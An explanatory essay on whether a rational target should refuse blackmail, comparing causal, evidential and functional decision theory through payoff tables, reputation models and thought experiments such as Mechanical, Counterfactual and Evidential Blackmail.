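# Refusing Blackmail: Does It Matter How the Blackmailer Decides?

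## Threats, policies and three theories of choice

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat of harm, such as revealing a secret unless the target pays. Whether a rational target should pay is a question for both decision theory and game theory. Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A common answer is that the target should refuse, because people who threaten for gain leave alone anyone who would not pay. This answer assumes that the blackmailer's decision to threaten depends on what the target would do. People who give the answer often leave this assumption unstated, and it could be false of any particular blackmailer.

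### The mayor and the crime boss

Take a newly elected mayor with a secret, and a crime boss who has found it out. He can threaten to publish the secret unless she does what he wants, or he can leave her alone. If he threatens, she can comply or refuse. The payoffs are these:

| | Mayor would comply | Mayor would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Crime boss threatens | mayor −10, crime boss +20 | mayor −100, crime boss −1 |
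| Crime boss does not threaten | mayor 0, crime boss 0 | mayor 0, crime boss 0 |

Each number measures how good or bad a result is for one party, and the argument does not depend on comparing the crime boss's units with hers. The −1 is his loss from publishing after a refusal.

Suppose the message has arrived and the mayor is sure that the blackmailer means it. She loses 10 if she complies and 100 if she refuses. Nothing she does now can unsend the message, so complying is the better act by 90.

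A week earlier, the crime boss is deciding whether to write to the mayor. By writing, he would gain 20 if she would comply and lose 1 if she would refuse. If he knows that she would refuse, he doesn't write, and she ends up with 0, whereas a mayor known for complying ends up with −10. So a reputation for refusing is worth 10 to her because it prevents the threat, even though actually refusing would leave her 90 worse off than giving in.

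Both sides of the debate accept this. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, tells the same story about a Donald who has committed an indiscretion and a Stormy who has found out. Donald is better off paying her hush money, but he would be even better off if Stormy knew him to be the irrational sort who would expose them both. Schwarz still thinks Donald should pay. Others think the advantage of being someone who refuses shows that refusing is rational.

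The figure of 90 comes from comparing two acts after a threat, and the figure of 10 comes from comparing two policies before one. An act is what an agent does in a situation that has already come about, while a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet, including situations that never arise.

### Threats, credibility and commitment

A threat, in its simplest form, is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) similarly describes the threatener as promising to do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". He suggests the word "warning" for cases in which the speaker would want to act anyway. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat, whereas telling him that one will call the police is a warning. A bank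 that says it will repossess the house of a borrower who stops paying is also giving a warning, because repossession would then be in the bank's interest. A borrower who never gives in to threats, and mistakes this warning for one, will lose the house.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion workable, gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Her demand comes with a threat, because pressing the button would get her nothing she wants.

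Other cases are harder to classify because people disagree about what would have happened by default. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum post on this difficulty, describes blackmail as a choice between two options that both leave the target worse off than the default, whereas trade leaves both sides better off than it. One commenter imagines a bystander who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000. That looks like blackmail if the bystander would otherwise have rescued the child for free, and like a repellent sale if he would otherwise have walked on. The minimal definition leads to the same classifications, because it depends on what the threatener would want to do if he had no demand to make.

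A threat of this kind has a built-in weakness, because carrying it out after the target has refused only leaves the threatener worse off. A threat is credible to the extent that the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. The payoff table is based on a fully credible threat. A crime boss who was bluffing would publish nothing after a refusal, and the mayor's payoff would be about 0 instead of −100.

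Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of his 1959 lecture, lists four ways for a threatener to make his threat credible. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational, which is easiest if he really is.

Binding oneself is a form of commitment, which means restricting one's later conduct in a way that others can learn of and believe. In Schelling's example, a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop forces the other car to yield, but only if the other driver realises what has happened.

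Targets can commit themselves too. If hypnotic suggestions were unbreakable, the mayor could livestream a session in which a hypnotist implants the suggestion never to give in to blackmail. Every would-be blackmailer who watched would then know that a threat would earn him −1, as in the right-hand column of the table. Schelling describes simpler devices that have the same effect, such as time locks on bank vaults and signs on trucks saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and the lock. He also stresses that obstinacy protects a target only before the threatener has committed himself. If the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

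Almost everyone agrees that a mayor who can bind herself in advance to refuse should do so. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on ideas that developed around the online forum LessWrong, treats this as agreed by all parties, at least when the blackmailer is a near-perfect predictor who would not have made the threat without expecting payment. There is much more disagreement about whether a mayor who never saw the hypnotist should refuse anyway.

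### The argument for refusal

With these terms in hand, the standard argument runs as follows.

1. If the target would comply, threatening pays the threatener (+20 rather than 0).
2. If the target would refuse, threatening costs the threatener (−1 rather than 0).
3. The threatener's choice depends on the target's policy: he threatens a target who would comply and leaves alone a target who would refuse. *This is the premise at issue.*
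4. The target is better off with no threat (0) than complying with one (−10).
5. A rational target follows the policy that leaves it best off.

Therefore a rational target refuses.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 come straight from the table. Premise 3 requires more than a rational threatener, even though a rational man would not accept a loss of 1 for no gain. The crime boss must know, or be able to predict, what this mayor would do. If he cannot tell one mayor from another, he will go by how mayors behave on average, and her own policy will make little difference to him. He must also be free to act on what he knows. Someone who has already bound himself to threaten, or who threatens out of spite, may know that she will refuse and threaten her anyway.

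Another commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* offers a weaker version of the premise, that committing oneself to refuse "decreases the chance that you'll be threatened in the first place". This is surely true of many blackmailers, but it does not by itself support the conclusion. Each threat that is still made now leads to a loss of 100 instead of 10, so whether refusing is better depends on how far the chance falls.

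Schwarz could accept the first four premises but reject premise 5. On this view, a mayor who has already received the message should pay, because she is now choosing an act and it is too late to choose a policy.

### Responsive and unresponsive threateners

A responsive threatener is one whose decision to threaten depends on what the target would do on receiving the threat. An unresponsive threatener's decision does not depend on this. Against a fully responsive crime boss, a policy of complying gets the mayor −10 and a policy of refusing gets her 0. Against an unresponsive boss who threatens, complying gets her −10 and refusing gets her −100. If the unresponsive boss never threatens, her policy makes no difference. Real threateners may well fall in between, reading some targets correctly and misjudging others.

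A threatener is unresponsive when his decision to threaten does not depend on anything about the target. He is easy to mistake for a responsive one, because the punishment in any threat depends on what the target does. A commenter under *Blackmail, continued*, a discussion of blackmail among groups of targets, bets that an ordinary American prosecutor works like a short computer script, though the comment is a caricature and supplies no evidence about prosecutors. The script threatens every defendant with many charges, settles for a reasonable conviction if he pleads guilty, and seeks the harshest punishment if he does not. A defendant with a famous policy of never pleading guilty gets the same list of charges as everybody else, followed by the heavier sentence.

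### Three theories of choice, and updatelessness

The dependence in premise 3 is odd because the mayor's choice cannot have caused the crime boss's. He decided last week, and she decides today. But if he predicted her well, his choice still matches hers. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should take such a match into account when choosing, and their usual test is Newcomb's problem. In it, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

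Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, given its current situation. In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value E(V | do(*a*), *x*), where *x* is what the agent has observed and do(*a*) means setting the act to *a* and changing only what is causally downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and typically leaves with $1,000. A CDT mayor who has received a credible threat complies, because nothing she does now can affect whether it was sent.

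Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand, maximising the ordinary conditional expectation, E(V | *x*, *a*). Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both, so an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. But the EDT mayor, too, complies with blackmail, because she has already observed the threat, and given that observation, she expects to lose 10 if she complies and 100 if she refuses.

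Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as a rival to both, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events when both depend on the output of the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would give us no information about the other. An accurate prediction and the act it predicts are related in the same way as the two sums.

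An FDT agent therefore takes one box. If the crime boss wrote only because of an accurate prediction about the mayor, the FDT mayor compares a world in which her procedure yields "comply" and she loses 10 with a world in which it yields "refuse" and no message comes, so she refuses. If the crime boss is unresponsive, his decision does not depend on her procedure, and she complies like the other two. A procedure that in fact yields "refuse" does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it yielded "comply" means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from such suppositions.

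An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Wei Dai first set out a theory of this kind in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across all possible world histories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats updatelessness as separate from the dispute between CDT and EDT, so an agent could reason evidentially and still be updateless. FDT includes updatelessness, so the FDT mayor does not treat the message's arrival as fixed when she imagines refusing.

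An updateless mayor who has received the message follows the rule she would have chosen before the election, when she did not know whether any message would come or from whom. Refusing a threat is ten times as bad for her as complying, so refusing is the better rule only if more than nine in ten of the blackmailers she might have met would have found out her policy first and stayed away from a refuser. If even a fifth of them write to every mayor in the country, the better rule is to comply.

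## When a policy of refusal pays

The updateless mayor's nine-in-ten rule is one case of a condition that applies to any target. Take two mayors who are alike except that one would comply with a threat and the other would refuse. Let q_c be the chance that someone threatens the complier, and q_r the chance that someone threatens the refuser. Complying costs c. Refusing brings an expected harm of h, which is the damage the threatener could do multiplied by the chance that he would really do it. Before any message arrives, the complier expects to lose q_c × c and the refuser expects to lose q_r × h. Refusal is the better policy when

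q_r × h < q_c × c, or equivalently q_r / q_c < c / h.

For the mayor, c is 10 and h is 100, so refusing is the better policy only if it cuts the chance of a threat to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If a complier has a 40% chance of receiving a threat and a refuser has an 8% chance, refusing prevents four threats in five, but the refuser still expects to lose 8 while the complier expects to lose 4. The mayor's payoffs are invented, so these calculations only illustrate the condition.

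If the crime boss is perfectly responsive, q_r is zero and the refuser loses nothing, however terrible the threat would have been. The standard argument for refusal assumes this case. If the boss makes mistakes, as the predictors in many published examples do, the size of the harm matters. When the boss wrongly threatens one refuser in twenty, a refuser loses 5 on average if the harm is 100, but 50 if the harm is 1,000. So the worse the threat is compared with the demand, the more accurate the threatener has to be for refusal to be the better policy.

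### When refusing deters nobody

If the threatener is unresponsive, q_r equals q_c, so the two cancel out and refusal is better only if h is less than c. The mayor would make the same comparison after receiving the message. She will usually find that complying is better, since a competent blackmailer asks for less than the harm he threatens.

Refusing can also make sense when the threat may be a bluff. In December 1958, an elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that she would throw it at him unless he gave her money. He gave her $3,420. The case comes from Ellsberg's lectures, and Casselman uses it in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* to explain the critical risk, Ellsberg's term for the chance of punishment above which the victim should comply. If complying would do the teller damage of 20, the acid would do damage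 of 100, and resisting a bluff would do none, his critical risk is 20/100. The mayor's is 10/100. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the crime boss would publish, then h is 5 and she should refuse, even though her refusal deters nobody. Casselman points out that the blackmailer's basic problem is to make the victim believe that the chance of punishment is above the critical risk.

Refusal is also better if complying would be worse for the victim than the threatened harm. If the crime boss demanded favours that would leave the mayor 120 worse off, she should let him publish. He would not ask for so much if he knew how she weighed the favours against exposure, but he may overestimate her fear of exposure.

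Finally, the crime boss still knows the secret after she has paid, so he can demand more. If he repeats the demand every year, she will have lost 110 after eleven payments, more than the 100 she would lose from publication. He might also take the payment and publish anyway. Let p be the chance that he publishes after a refusal and r the chance that he publishes after a payment. Her expected loss is 100p if she refuses and 10 + 100r if she pays, so she should pay only if doing so lowers the chance of publication by more than ten percentage points. For example, if he is certain to publish after a refusal and 95% likely to publish after a payment, she should refuse.

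### Mixed populations

Suppose a mayor chooses her policy before meeting one blackmailer, drawn at random from a population in which some threaten every mayor and the rest threaten only those who would comply. If her policy is to comply, she always receives a threat and loses 10. If her policy is to refuse, she loses 100 when she meets a blackmailer who threatens every mayor, and nothing otherwise.

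| Share of blackmailers who are unresponsive | Complier's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | refuse |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | refuse |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | no difference |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | comply |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | comply |

This share should be measured among the people who would threaten a complier, not among everyone who could learn the secret. Suppose a hundred people could learn the mayor's secret, and that 80 of them would never blackmail anyone, 16 would blackmail only a complier, and 4 would blackmail her regardless. The 80 don't affect the comparison, because they would leave her alone under either policy. Of the remaining 20, 4 are unresponsive, so the share is a fifth, not 4%. If one of the hundred learns the secret, a complier has a 20% chance of receiving a threat and expects to lose 2, whereas a refuser has a 4% chance and expects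 to lose 4.

If the mayor could tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, she could do better than either policy by complying with the unresponsive ones and refusing everyone else. With 5% of blackmailers unresponsive, her expected loss would fall to 0.5. But responsive blackmailers would then gain by pretending to be unresponsive.

### The threatener's odds

A responsive threatener can expect to gain from a threat even when the target will probably refuse. The crime boss gains 20 if the mayor complies and loses 1 if she refuses. If he thinks she will comply with probability p, he expects to gain 20p − (1 − p) by threatening her, which is positive whenever p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. Even if he thinks she is 90% likely to refuse, he expects to gain 1.1, so he will not be deterred. If he cannot tell which mayors would refuse, he will threaten all of them even if nineteen in twenty would.

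Other threateners need a higher chance of compliance than the crime boss does. In general, a threat is worth making if the chance of compliance is above L / (G + L), where G is what the threatener gains if the target complies and L is what he loses if the target refuses. Alice, for example, gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. Like the mayor, Bob would lose ten times as much by refusing as by paying. But Alice should threaten him only if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to pay, so she is much easier to deter than the crime boss. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a high ratio of possible gain to possible loss among the conditions for extortion to work well.

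Targets can sometimes change this ratio. In the same essay, Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to him. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, pressing hers costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000 in total. By the formula above, she now needs more than a 71% chance that he will pay. But Bob also loses more if she carries out her threat, so his refusal has to cut the chance of a threat to below an eleventh instead of a tenth.

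Some threateners have no such threshold, because they gain from a refusal too. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) makes this point about governments that pledge never to negotiate over hostages. A fanatical group may believe the pledge and still take hostages if a failed negotiation would advertise its cause or make martyrs of its members. Such a group is unresponsive to the policy even though it knows what the government will do.

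### What a threatener can respond to

Refusing can lower the chance of a threat only if threateners can find out who refuses. They might rely on the target's reputation, a public commitment, or a prediction of how the target reasons.

A blackmailer who goes by reputation looks at what the target did in the past. This gives even a CDT mayor a reason to refuse, since refusing today may cause later blackmailers to leave her alone, and she counts those future savings among the effects of her act.

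A public commitment also works through ordinary causes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Announcing such a policy makes giving in worse, because anyone who breaks it loses credibility. If the mayor has staked her career on never paying, and would therefore lose another 95 by paying, she loses 105 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. A CDT mayor would then refuse even after the threat has arrived.

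A commitment like this can fail if the threat is large enough. If the crime boss found a secret whose publication would cost the mayor 500, she would pay and accept the damage to her credibility. *Terrorism and game theory* describes the same problem for governments. If terrorists seize a sufficiently important person, the government may regret its pledge because it now expects holding out to do more harm than giving in. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to study when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. *Terrorism and game theory* credits them with showing that the strategy's success depends on the government's credibility.

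Suppose instead that the mayor has never faced a threat and has announced nothing, but the crime boss has studied how she thinks and threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay. Once his message arrives, the CDT mayor pays and the FDT mayor refuses.

CDT and FDT can both recommend becoming someone who refuses blackmail. A CDT mayor who hears that a predictor will examine her next month has a causal reason to make herself a refuser today, if she knows how. The two theories give different advice when the predictor has already examined her and she has not done this. So if a public no-ransom policy reduces kidnapping, its success is not evidence for FDT over CDT, because both theories recommend adopting a policy that deters kidnappers.

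### Paying one threatener and inviting others

Comparing c with h is not enough if other threateners are watching. Refusing will not deter a crime boss who threatens everybody, but paying him may attract responsive blackmailers who would otherwise have left the mayor alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that, for this reason, giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000.

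If paying now would bring n further threats that refusing would have prevented, and each costs the mayor another 10, paying costs 10 × (1 + n) in total, which is more than 100 when n is above 9. So the mayor should refuse even an unresponsive blackmailer if refusing would prevent at least ten further threats. If she expects it to prevent fewer than nine, she should pay.

The economist Reinhard Selten found it surprisingly hard to justify the idea that refusing one blackmailer would deter the next. In his chain-store game, the owner of a chain of shops faces a series of rivals, one in each town. Each rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and if one opens, the owner either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts them both. The owner is like the mayor, and each rival is like a blackmailer. It seems obvious that the owner should fight the early rivals to frighten off the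 rest.

However, the owner has no reason to fight the last rival, since there is nobody left to frighten. The last rival knows this and opens his shop whatever happened in the other towns. The owner therefore gains nothing by fighting the second-to-last rival, because the last one will come regardless. The second-to-last rival knows this too, so he also opens his shop, and the same argument applies back to the first. Likewise, a mayor who knows that she will meet exactly twenty blackmailers before she retires pays all twenty. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do.

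*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) found that a little doubt is enough to restore the obvious answer. In one example, the rivals think there is a 1-in-10 chance that the owner enjoys price wars, and each rival would gain as much by entering if the owner gave way as he would lose if the owner fought. An owner who in fact hates price wars will still fight any early rival, because giving way once would reveal his weakness and bring in everyone who comes later. The rivals realise this and stay out until only three are left. The first of those three then enters. If the owner gives way, the last two enter as well. If the owner fights, the next rival raises his estimate that the owner enjoys price wars to 1 in 4 and is undecided about entering. If the rivals initially put the chance at only 1 in 1,000, they still stay out as long as more than ten remain.

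The mayor would need far more blackmailers than this, because the crime boss has so little to lose. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a rival stays out if his doubt is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of rivals left, including himself, and 1 − b is the lowest chance of surrender that makes entering worthwhile. In their example b is 1/2, but the crime boss's threshold is 1 in 21, so his b is 20/21. By their formula, a doubt of 1 in 10 would deter him only if at least 48 blackmailers are left, and a doubt of 1 in 1,000 only if at least 142 are. Kreps and Wilson don't give these two figures, which are rough because the formula assumes that the owner gains more by keeping one rival away than he loses by fighting one. The mayor saves only 10 for each threat she prevents and loses an extra 90 for each one she refuses. Kreps and Wilson report that the same basic pattern appears with smaller savings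 if the series is long enough, though its ending is more complicated.

The mayor must also care enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson show that an owner who discounts later profits too heavily gives way to the first rival. The mayor's cut-off is a discount factor of 0.9, which means that a saving at the next threat is worth nine-tenths as much to her as the same saving now. If her discount factor is lower, even an endless series of prevented threats is worth less to her than the 90 she would lose by refusing today.

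Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions with a different kind of doubt. In their model the established firm always loses by fighting, but its rivals think there is a very small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting everyone. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that other players use to predict its behaviour. If there were no doubt, past behaviour would be irrelevant to these predictions, which is why Selten's owner gains nothing by fighting. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that a fight happens, but the chance that fighting would deter a rival does not. So a mayor with a good reputation might hardly ever have to refuse anyone.

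It is less clear how often real threateners have the doubts these models depend on. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used in price wars against new competitors, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter anyone else. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an economist could get almost any result out of such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they say game theory cannot help with that choice.

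Threateners may also have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival who faces the same owner repeatedly, where neither is sure how tough the other is. Some of these rivals do better by entering even if a price war is certain, so they are unresponsive, like the fanatical hostage-takers. A weaker rival has a reason to imitate them, which leads to a game of chicken in which both sides take losses while each waits for the other to give in. If only one side expects to play many rounds, the other has little reason to hold out. A mayor who expects a series of one-time blackmailers is therefore in a stronger position than one whose blackmailer plans to return every year.

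Unlike a price war, blackmail is also rarely visible to outsiders. If the mayor pays quietly, other blackmailers will not hear of it, and the crime boss she paid is the person most likely to demand more. If she refuses and the crime boss publishes the secret, everyone can see that she refused, but nobody can threaten her with it again.

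## Blackmailers who predict the answer

Decision theorists have built several thought experiments in which a blackmailer predicts the target's answer before deciding whether to threaten, like the crime boss who has studied how the mayor thinks.

A blackmailer of this kind has to predict what the target would do in a situation that may never arise. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post defending a version of FDT, calls someone who does this a counterfactual predictor. In Newcomb's problem the agent always faces the predicted choice, but a blackmailer who expects the target to refuse never sends the letter. The post's example is a criminal who can encrypt a company's data and charge $100 to restore it. If the company refused, he would have wasted the attack and have the police after him, so he attacks only if he predicts that it will pay.

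### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends him a blackmail letter when it starts, and she cannot stop it once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he would pay on receiving the letter. The question is whether he should pay once he has received it.

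This is the Mechanical Blackmail problem. The program removes the usual weakness of threats. The blackmailer doesn't have to be willing to ruin herself after a refusal, because she can no longer stop the program by the time the target reads the letter. But she gains only $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses. By the formula L / (G + L), she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure he will pay, whereas the crime boss needed to be only about 5% sure.

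A CDT target begins by taking account of the letter, which tells him that the program is running. He then imagines paying and refusing, and each time changes only what his act would cause. His act cannot cause the letter or the prediction, so he leaves both as they are:

E(V | do(pay), letter) = −$1,000

E(V | do(refuse), letter) = −$1,000,000

He pays, and when he imagines refusing, he imagines that a perfect predictor got him wrong. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as a general feature of CDT. A CDT agent reasons as if its act could change while every prediction of that act stayed the same, even if the predictor has direct access to how the agent decides.

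An EDT target also takes the letter as given, and asks which act would be better news. Refusing would mean losing $1,000,000 and paying would mean losing $1,000, so he pays too. If the predictor is perfect, however, the letter proves that he will pay. Refusing then has probability zero, so its conditional expected value is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores acts with zero probability, which leaves paying as the only option. If the predictor is even slightly fallible, the EDT target can compare the two acts, and he gets the same figures as the CDT target.

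An FDT target uses the letter differently. His decision procedure has one output for the case in which a letter comes and another for the case in which none does, and the letter tells him only that he should be thinking about the first. He supposes that this output is "pay", then that it is "refuse", and each time he changes everything that depends on it, including the blackmailer's prediction:

E(V | do(FDT(letter) = pay)) = −$1,000

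E(V | do(FDT(letter) = refuse)) = $0

If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and starts the program. If it is "refuse", she predicts refusal and leaves her target alone, so he refuses.

| | What stays fixed when the target imagines refusing | What changes | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the prediction, the letter and the running program | his act and its effects | $1,000,000 |
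| EDT | the letter, and whatever he can infer from it | his act and what it is evidence for | $1,000,000 |
| FDT | the blackmailer's rule of threatening only those who would pay | his act, the prediction, the letter and the program | $0 |

This works even if the blackmailer and the target decide in completely different ways. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that the target's way of deciding is an input to the predictor's decision, so their choices match.

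Schwarz objects that the letter has already come. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and FDT both require the agent to imagine something impossible. A CDT agent imagines outwitting a predictor who is never wrong, while an FDT agent imagines that he would have seen something other than what he sees. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT's assumption because agents who reason from it lose less money.

Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, CDT and EDT targets would both pay to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT target doesn't need to bind himself. He also wouldn't want to switch to CDT after receiving the letter, because a target who would switch at that point would pay the blackmailer, and she would have predicted that too.

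### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Someone who would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse gets a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average loss of $900. An FDT target therefore refuses, even after the letter arrives and he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that refusing will cost him $1,000,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* calls this kind of loss "the price of a policy".

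Yudkowsky and Soares then write that FDT pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. This must be a slip, because 0.011% is less than 0.09%, and a refuser would lose only $110 on average. Paying and refusing break even at 0.1%. They probably meant 0.11%, at which a refuser would lose $1,100 on average.

These figures assume that the blackmailer never overlooks anyone who would pay. If she missed half of them, a policy of paying would cost only $500 on average, and FDT would recommend paying even at an error rate of 0.09%.

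A blackmailer with that error rate might give up blackmail, though. She would lose $900 on average for each refuser she considered and gain $1,000 for each payer, so she would lose money overall if there were more than ten refusers for every nine payers.

How accurate a predictor must be to affect FDT's advice depends on what happens to the people it misjudges. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they get there. Being left behind would cost him $1,000,000. Both sums are the same as in Mechanical Blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* considers a version in which the driver wrongly rescues 30% of those who would not pay. A refuser still expects to lose $700,000, so even a rather poor predictor makes refusal very costly. The blackmailer has to be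 much more accurate than the driver before the predictions affect FDT's advice, because a refuser loses $1,000,000 when the blackmailer misjudges him but gets a free ride when the driver does.

The target may also doubt whether the blackmailer predicts anything. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes that an agent should weight any supposed link between its decision and someone else's by the probability that the link is real. Suppose a target thinks the blackmailer has a 99% chance of being a perfect predictor and a 1% chance of being someone who threatens everybody. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of $10,000, ten times as much as paying. The post recommends checking a predictor's record, with randomised trials if possible, but someone with 24 hours to answer a blackmail letter can rarely do this.

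### Counterfactual Blackmail and Retro Blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a problem called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the target is an artificial agent that has grown rich by trading on the stock market. An AI researcher obtains the agent's source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. After he releases the virus, it stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. The researcher hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

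If a CDT agent finds that the virus has already been released, it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can see from the agent's code that it would pay, so he releases the virus, which he would not have done if the code showed that the agent would refuse.

This case has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail, but the demand is two-thirds of the harm instead of a thousandth. Refusal can therefore be the better policy even if the predictor is quite bad. If the researcher wrongly released the virus against 60% of refusers, a refuser would lose $90 million on average, less than the $100 million that a payer loses. With the same error rate in Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser would lose $600,000 on average, while a payer would lose $1,000.

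Soares and Fallenstein first suggest making the CDT agent updateless. The best policy is to refuse to pay if the virus appears, so the agent refuses. They say the agent in a sense behaves as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. An agent that could tell would do even better, by refusing inside the prediction and paying if a virus ever appeared by mistake.

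An ordinary CDT agent that can change its own code will also rewrite itself to refuse blackmail if it knows that the researcher is about to steal the code. It has the same causal reason for doing so as the mayor who hears that a predictor will examine her next month.

In Retro Blackmail, the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself only after the researcher has obtained a copy of its original code, but before he has decided whether to release the virus. Both know this, so the researcher has to work out from the old code whether the agent will rewrite itself.

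A CDT agent sees four possibilities:

| | Agent rewrites itself to refuse | Agent leaves itself as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher predicts that it will rewrite itself | no virus, loses nothing | no virus, loses nothing |
| Researcher predicts that it will not | virus, loses $150 million | virus, loses $100 million |

The agent cannot now alter the copy, so it treats the row as fixed. Rewriting itself makes no difference in the top row and costs an extra $50 million in the bottom row. The agent therefore doesn't rewrite itself, the researcher predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the agent were certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from making the change.

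They think the agent should instead reason that the copy has the same code and faces the same question, so it will reach the same answer. This rules out the top-right and bottom-left cells. The agent either rewrites itself and loses nothing or leaves itself alone and loses $100 million, so it should rewrite itself. A CDT agent needs more than updatelessness to get this result. If it chooses its policy by looking only at what the policy would cause, it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because its policy has no causal effect on the stolen copy. It also has to treat the copy's output as depending on the same procedure as its own, as an FDT agent does.

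For a CDT agent, then, what matters is when the blackmailer got the information he bases his prediction on, even if the researcher has not yet decided what to do. If a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon, it will refuse blackmailers who study it after noon but keep paying those who copied its code before noon. If someone copied the code before the agent first ran, the agent never had a chance to protect itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an AI system that started out with CDT would not correct this fault by improving itself.

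Making the prediction later would not help either. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor who runs the same calculation once before a CDT agent chooses and once afterwards. The agent expects both calculations to give the same result. But neither uses the agent's actual choice, so the agent treats both results as independent of it.

### When the harm would happen anyway

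Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem has the same kind of agent and researcher, but no virus. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is going to be a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if he asked for it. He sends his message in exactly two cases:

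- there is no scandal and the agent would pay;
- there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

The message explains this rule and asks for the money, without revealing which case it is. The researcher is known to be honest.

An EDT agent pays. Given that it has received the message, paying means there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot prevent the scandal. An FDT agent also refuses. It accepts that its answer affects whether the message comes, but its answer doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

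The expected losses show how badly the EDT agent does:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | gets the message and pays $100 million | gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | gets no message, loses nothing | gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

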